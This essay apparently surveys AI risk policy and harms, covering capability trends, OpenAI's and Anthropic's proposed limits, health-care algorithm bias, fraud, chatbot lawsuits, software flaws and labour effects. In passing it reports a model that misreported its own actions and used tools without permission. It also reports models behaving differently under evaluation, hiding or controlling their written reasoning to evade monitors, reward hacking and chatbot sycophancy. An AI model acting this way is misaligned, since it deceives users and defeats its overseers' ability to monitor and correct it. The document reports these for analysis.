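A more serious difficulty is that most of these gains come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's internal figures support him on the level of ability. Its *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours, far below 27.

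The same data nevertheless show rapid change. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even if it only doubled every seven months, it would grow elevenfold in two years, so a rule that took that long to make would apply to very different systems.

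### Where the method breaks down

Expected loss depends on probabilities, and nobody has reliable probabilities for the largest dangers. A hospital can count wrong doses, and aviation regulators can count crashes per million flights, but there is no record of past cases of humanity losing control of AI. If one expert puts the yearly probability of such a catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, their expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the amount each would spend on prevention.

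A system that passes every test may still fail many times in widespread use. If it completes 1,000 independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems may behave differently when people are evaluating them, in which case more trials of the same kind would not help much.

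Outsiders often cannot see the evidence that exists. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

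Experts who fear the same outcome can disagree about its timing. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Even most people who worry about existential risk expect such dangers to be a few years away.

People can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Anthropic's practices are far from adequate to achieve that. Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it, while the US congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic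 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A better estimate of the risk might not lead Amodei and Casar to agree, because they also differ on how much risk AI's benefits can justify.

### The cost of premature rules

Rules written before a danger is well understood may regulate the wrong thing. For example, lawmakers might regulate only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, assuming that the most dangerous models need the most computing power. Such a rule would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, according to company figures reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Bengio and colleagues propose capability milestones, which avoid this mistake but require a good way to measure capability. They would also protect low-risk uses and academic research from undue bureaucracy.

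Cautious developers can also fall behind less cautious competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months of extra testing, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it.

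This reply addresses rivalry between countries, but not the harm to a patient who has to wait longer for a treatment because regulators delayed the model that would have found it. Anyone who argues for early action has to count that harm as part of *C*.

### Could preventing small failures allow larger ones?

A stranger objection comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. The argument about AI has the same structure:

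1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures. A "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions, since locking a front door does not lead to more dangerous burglaries.

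Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, one temporary lapse would be enough for disaster, and a later lapse would do more damage.

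A second group would limit the damage instead, as a net would for the climber. The paper responds that the same fallible people would have to maintain the net, and that some damage is irreversible. It concedes that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. For example, handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier, and the climber could also grab them as she fell.

The remaining reply is that the first failure is not the only one that matters. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. The authors accept this but doubt that later AI disasters are set in advance in the same way. Others hope that people would learn from a serious failure. The authors reply that the same reasoning applies to every new climb, though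 they admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks one bad fall could end all climbing.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, while with them a failure would kill 100,000 but has only a 5% chance of happening. The safety measures then reduce the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 5,000. The argument therefore holds only if failure remains very likely whatever people do, and the support for this is mostly analogies. Developers can also learn from failures much less serious than one that kills 10,000 people, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach.

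The third premise does not fit every safety measure. Chalk helps the climber get higher, but an instruction to stop at four feet limits how far the climber can fall. A pause or a limit on capability would likewise make AI less powerful when it fails, so the argument gives some support to such measures. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

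### A cancelled release and a proposed limit

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about going ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. According to an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

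OpenAI had tested the model, judged the risk unacceptable and gone back to reduce it, as the cycle requires. Comparison with GPT-6 Astra is a practical standard, but finding that the new model was worse does not show that the old one was safe enough. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

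Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed standards for the whole industry. It calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Before the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

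To define the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to what comes next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and there are *N* tokens, then

*loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)*, with *n = N*, and *perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A probability of one half would give a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better.

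Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures as a first step in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. thezvi replied in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss and the models' mathematical ability may simply have improved at the same time. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could place one of its models on OpenAI's scale, at 0.819, only because it divided text into tokens the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test texts.

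Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives the figures that he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from the capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

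| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thought that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking.

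He preferred a combination of measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Common Dreams describes legislative proposals in which Amodei suggested that such a delay might last 60 to 90 days.

The two companies are closer than the dispute over perplexity suggests, since OpenAI never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Both also face a difficulty with monitoring, the condition OpenAI would attach to its first threshold. Much of today's monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Kaplan acknowledged that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of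 its written reasoning when asked to. He still expected that stronger independent monitors could help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with evaluations.

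## How AI makes existing social problems worse

Software can do serious harm even if it is much simpler than the most advanced models, to which limits on perplexity or capability apply. In the 2010s, American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a simple program that predicted their future medical costs. It passed over many of the sickest Black patients.

Harms of this kind are usually older than the software. To find out whether AI made one worse, researchers have to compare two amounts:

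*added harm = harm with AI − harm that would have occurred without it*

Researchers can often observe how much harm occurs with AI, but they have to estimate how much would have occurred without it. For example, when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a scam message, AI has added no harm if the criminal would have written an equally good message by hand. The difference between the two amounts can also be negative, which means AI reduced the problem.

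### How a system amplifies a social pattern

AI can amplify a social problem in up to four steps. A social pattern enters the data a system learns from, or the quantity it predicts. The system reproduces the pattern in its outputs. Organisations then apply those outputs to large numbers of people. Finally, the outputs change what people do, and their behaviour becomes data for later systems.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police make 60% of their patrols in the first. Officers record the crimes they come across, so the first district also has 60% of the recorded crime, and a program trained on the records predicts more crime there. If the police divide their patrols in proportion to the predictions, the split stays at 60 to 40 every year, so the bias persists but doesn't grow. If they instead send every patrol to the district with the higher prediction, recorded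 crime in the other district falls to zero, which makes the decision look correct in the next year's data.

Large-scale use can also spread a system's errors before anyone measures them. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate. The model performed poorly, but these figures do not show that patients fared worse than without it, because doctors also look for sepsis themselves.

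### A health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Because this help is expensive, they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

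The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The software used insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

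But cost is a misleading measure of need when some people receive less care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that come with poverty, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

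The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted result relies on hindsight, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded after the software had made its predictions. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new programs in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the program predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness.

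The audit establishes that the algorithm carried an inequality in past spending over into decisions about future care. It does not show whom the hospital would have chosen without the software, so whether the algorithm made matters worse depends on the alternative. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so a lottery would have given them fewer places than the algorithm did, while a good predictor of illness would have given them many more. Doctors working alone might have done better or worse. When they had the scores, they enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

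### What happened after the audit

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A biased program does more harm when it is widely used, but one correction can also improve decisions at every hospital that installs it.

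New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose Optum division sold the software. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*).

Federal rules now prohibit the health-care organisations they cover from discriminating through decision-support tools. The regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (reprinted by CustomsMobile), also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. This requirement would have applied to the 2019 algorithm only because it used age and sex. A tool that used only past costs could have the same racial bias and fall outside this requirement, although the general ban on discrimination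 would still apply.

In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health software, published a rule that will weaken another set of federal requirements from 28 December. Developers of predictive tools will no longer have to meet requirements for risk management or provide "source attributes", details of how a tool was made and what it does, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* page describes the changes as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical-device rules and discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). But hospitals may find it harder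 to learn what a tool predicts, the detail that explained the bias in 2019.

Researchers have made such bias easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers used to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets. They needed data on only 1,024 patients to find the least biased of the three.

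Some healthcare algorithms reduce racial disparities. Patient Safety Learning's *Impact of healthcare algorithms on racial and ethnic disparities* (2023) reports that a review for a US government agency found reductions when developers deliberately included race to correct a known inequality, for example in allocating kidney transplants. However, evidence on whether algorithms reduce or worsen disparities is limited. HCN Health's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare* summarises a review of 63 studies, of which 51 were modelling exercises and only one was a randomised trial. Most of the studies therefore estimated what an algorithm would do and did not measure what happened to patients.

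The people an algorithm assists or replaces may also be more biased than the algorithm. The AI Incident Database (2019) reproduces a news report in which the computer scientist Rayid Ghani discusses tests where machine-learning systems were biased, but less so than human decision-makers.

### How people learn bias from a machine

The final step of amplification, in which a system's outputs change people's behaviour, is hard to observe in a hospital. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied it in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

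In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new groups of faces, and it classified 65% of the groups as more sad.

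The program had exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the answers were random except that 53% were "sad", a program that guessed "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2% of them (0.53² + 0.47²). A program that always answered "sad" would match 53%, and training therefore favors it. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this bias, it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

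Next, they had new participants judge the faces, see another answer and decide whether to change their own. The researchers measured each participant's first answer, before the other answer appeared, so copying could not explain the results. They also varied where the other answers came from and what they told participants about them, with 50 people in each condition:

| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
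|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change; average 51.5% | |

Participants who knew they were working with AI averaged 56.3% over the whole exercise, up from 49.9% beforehand. The difference was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Both the AI's more biased answers and the "AI" label contributed to the increase. Participants changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

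In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated the figure by about 25 points. After working with it, participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (effect size 0.28), an increase of only about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (effect size 0.32). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

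The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing some of these images, participants looked at six photographs of people of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups had an effect size of 0.46.

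The control groups make this unusually direct evidence that AI increased a bias. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a new system on the participants' more biased answers, so they did not test whether the loop repeats. They also do not know how long the effect lasts. Participants' initial bias towards "sad" disappeared with practice, and the learned bias might also fade once people stopped working with the AI.

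### Fraud and deepfakes

AI can increase fraud by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose writing a personal message takes $10 worth of a criminal's time, and one recipient in a thousand sends $2,000. The average gain is $2 per message, so the scam loses money. If a text generator cuts the cost to five cents, the same scam makes an average profit of $1.95 per message. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, can also make victims more likely to pay, for example when a request for money comes in the voice of the victim's daughter.

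Only some AI-assisted fraud adds to the total amount of fraud, since criminals who already ran profitable scams may have switched to AI tools. How much AI has added is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that systematic data on AI-assisted scams are scarce. Total fraud losses don't isolate the effect of AI, because they also depend on how many people bank and shop online and how many victims report the crime.

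The case that AI makes the problem worse is stronger for fake intimate images. A teenager with no editing skills can now make one from a classmate's school photograph. Many of these images would not exist without AI, so researchers can attribute the harm to AI without knowing how common they are.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in their own state's courts instead of waiting for federal rules on AI (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The suits allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026).

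The states argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and changes to how the chatbot treats young users. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists these demands and notes that no court has established the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026) reports that some states also want OpenAI to delete personal information that they say it collected unlawfully from minors.

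The suits followed one by Florida in June and dozens by private plaintiffs. Forty-two attorneys general had written to leading AI companies in December 2025 about at least six deaths allegedly involving chatbots, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Its spokesman said that no system could be perfect and that the company would add more safeguards. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, so the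 remaining 10% is a very large group, and it probably includes most of those who talk to the chatbot about their distress.

A list of deaths among users cannot show that chatbots have made suicide more common. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway. That would be 1,000 deaths even if the chatbot had no effect. A transcript can be much better evidence in a particular case, for example if it shows that the chatbot encouraged a plan the user had been doubting. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would also have to count the people chatbots persuaded to seek help. The states could win their consumer protection claims without that estimate, by proving that OpenAI misled people about the risks.

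There is firmer evidence for a milder harm called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading models often give sycophantic replies. Such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet users trusted and preferred the chatbots that gave them. A company that trains its models to please users may therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

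### Software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a computer system. The international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. It recorded 49,972 in 2025, and security forecasters expected about 59,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

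Even if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number can rise, because 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. But VulnCheck's counts of newly exploited flaws, which include flaws recorded in earlier years, have not doubled so far. VulnCheck found 884 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, a pace of about 1,000 a year.

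Exploitation may still catch up, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 new records in the first eight months of 2026. If its figures are comparable with the November total, more than 42,000 flaws were added in about eleven weeks. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited was 80 days in the first half of the year, down from 120 in 2025.

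More recorded flaws also do not necessarily mean more flaws. Zero Day Clock notes that the CVE programme now lets more organisations issue identifiers, and for this reason does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. When AI finds an old flaw, that flaw was already there to be discovered, and recording it gives the software's maker a chance to fix it before an attacker finds it.

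Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one.

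AI has clearly increased the workload of security teams, partly by producing material that is useless to everyone. Researchers at VulnCheck review proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate an attack. By mid-August 2026 they had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, 87% of the total for 2025. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that fake AI-generated exploits have become common for well-known flaws, and that many of the files his team rejects contain no exploit code at all. Time that security teams spend testing fakes is time they can't spend installing real fixes.

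### What incident counts leave out

Counts of reported AI incidents don't measure how much harm each incident did, though researchers and journalists often use them as evidence that harm from AI is growing. In the AI Incident Database, the whole case of the biased health-care algorithm is a single entry, *Incident 124*, even though the algorithm belonged to a class of tools used on about 200 million people a year. A fake video that embarrassed one politician could also be a single entry.

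The timing of entries can also mislead. The news reports in Incident 124 date from 2019, but the patients in the audit received their scores between 2013 and 2015. Nobody reported the harm when it happened, because no individual patient or doctor could see it. Glickman and Sharot's participants were also unaware of how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, so people in their position would have had nothing to report.

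Even a complete list of AI incidents would need to be compared with how much people use AI. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per use would fall by a third, although total harm might still grow. Incident databases also leave out the harms that AI prevents, such as a cyberattack avoided because a model found the security flaw first. A hospital can measure the harm a tool causes and prevents by introducing it ward by ward in random order and comparing what happens to patients with and without it.

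## Social and economic effects without precedent

Some problems that AI can worsen, such as hospitals overlooking sick patients and criminals writing scam letters, existed long before it. Other effects of AI might have no close precedent. A change could be unprecedented in its size, its speed, its kind, or the range of occupations it affects at once.

Earlier technologies set a high standard for what counts as unprecedented. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, so a huge loss of jobs in one line of work would not be new. Nor would a technology be unprecedented just because it affected many parts of society, since the internet reached offices, shops and schools within about twenty years.

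Electricity spread more slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through shared shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing it with one large motor. They gained much more by giving each machine its own small motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building. AI runs on computers that most offices already have, so it could spread faster, but offices may also need to reorganize their work before they gain much from it.

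The children of farm workers found jobs in factories and offices because tractors could not do that work. The most important difference from earlier machines would come if AI could learn any new job as quickly as a person and do it for less money. People who lost one job would then have far fewer others to move to.

### From automated tasks to jobs and wages

A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them before it can do the whole job. The effect on employment depends on how much more work customers want once it becomes cheaper:

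*workers needed = total output ÷ output per worker*

Suppose 100 clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a day, and AI doubles what each clerk can do. If the number of claims stays the same, the company needs only 50 clerks. It needs 75 if claims rise to 1,500, and 150 if they triple. The number of claims depends mostly on how many accidents people have, so many of the clerks are likely to lose their jobs. Programmers may be safer, because companies that could not afford custom software may order it when the price falls.

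Economists say AI substitutes for workers when it does a task in their place, and complements them when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. If AI types up routine insurance claims, a clerk can spend the day on disputed ones, and her pay may rise because fewer people can do the harder job. If AI instead handles the disputed claims and leaves her the routine ones, more people can do her job and her pay may fall, even if the company employs as many clerks as before.

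New technology also creates tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. About 8% of those who used chatbots without encouragement from their employer had taken on entirely new tasks as a result, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Where employers promoted chatbots, the figure was about 17%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other work.

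### What employment records show

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

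They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

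The 19% is a gap between exposed and less-exposed employment, not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. If a graduate becomes a nurse instead of a programmer, exposed employment falls and less-exposed employment rises, so one person widens the gap twice. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes two common alternative explanations less likely.

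In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee used the US government's monthly household survey instead. They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 pieces and had language models judge how much of each piece AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to today's agents. They compared the rise in each occupation's score with the change in its workforce between early 2023 and early 2026. Total employment did not fall in the occupations where AI had advanced most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points of additional exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computing job. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

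Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, especially in customer service and other office work, whereas public concern has centred on graduates and programmers. Remote work may explain part of the decline. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the estimated decline shrank by up to half.

This fits the findings of Fairlie and Wu (2026) in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They looked at unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. Unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They got the same result when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not started. However, a survey of this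 kind contains few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest increase.

None of the three American studies can say whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could, because they linked their survey to Danish government records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users:

*effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)*

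If pay rose by 5% for both chatbot users and non-users, the estimated effect would be zero, and the actual estimate was close to that. The estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. Employment of young workers had fallen in exposed Danish occupations as well, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

This is strong evidence against a large early effect, but the records end in December 2024, before agents came into wide use. The method also misses any harm that affects both groups, for example if a firm with chatbots wins customers from a firm without them and both then hire less.

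Firm-level American research points the other way. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI reduced their junior staff relative to their senior staff, mostly by hiring fewer juniors. They identified adopters from job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements show who uses a chatbot. On balance, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people for some office jobs, but nobody has established by how much.

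### Are the job losses unprecedented?

The social and economic effects of AI are not without precedent so far. An analysis of how the mix of American occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month in the United States and adding about 9,000 by making workers more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month is about one in every 10,000 American jobs.

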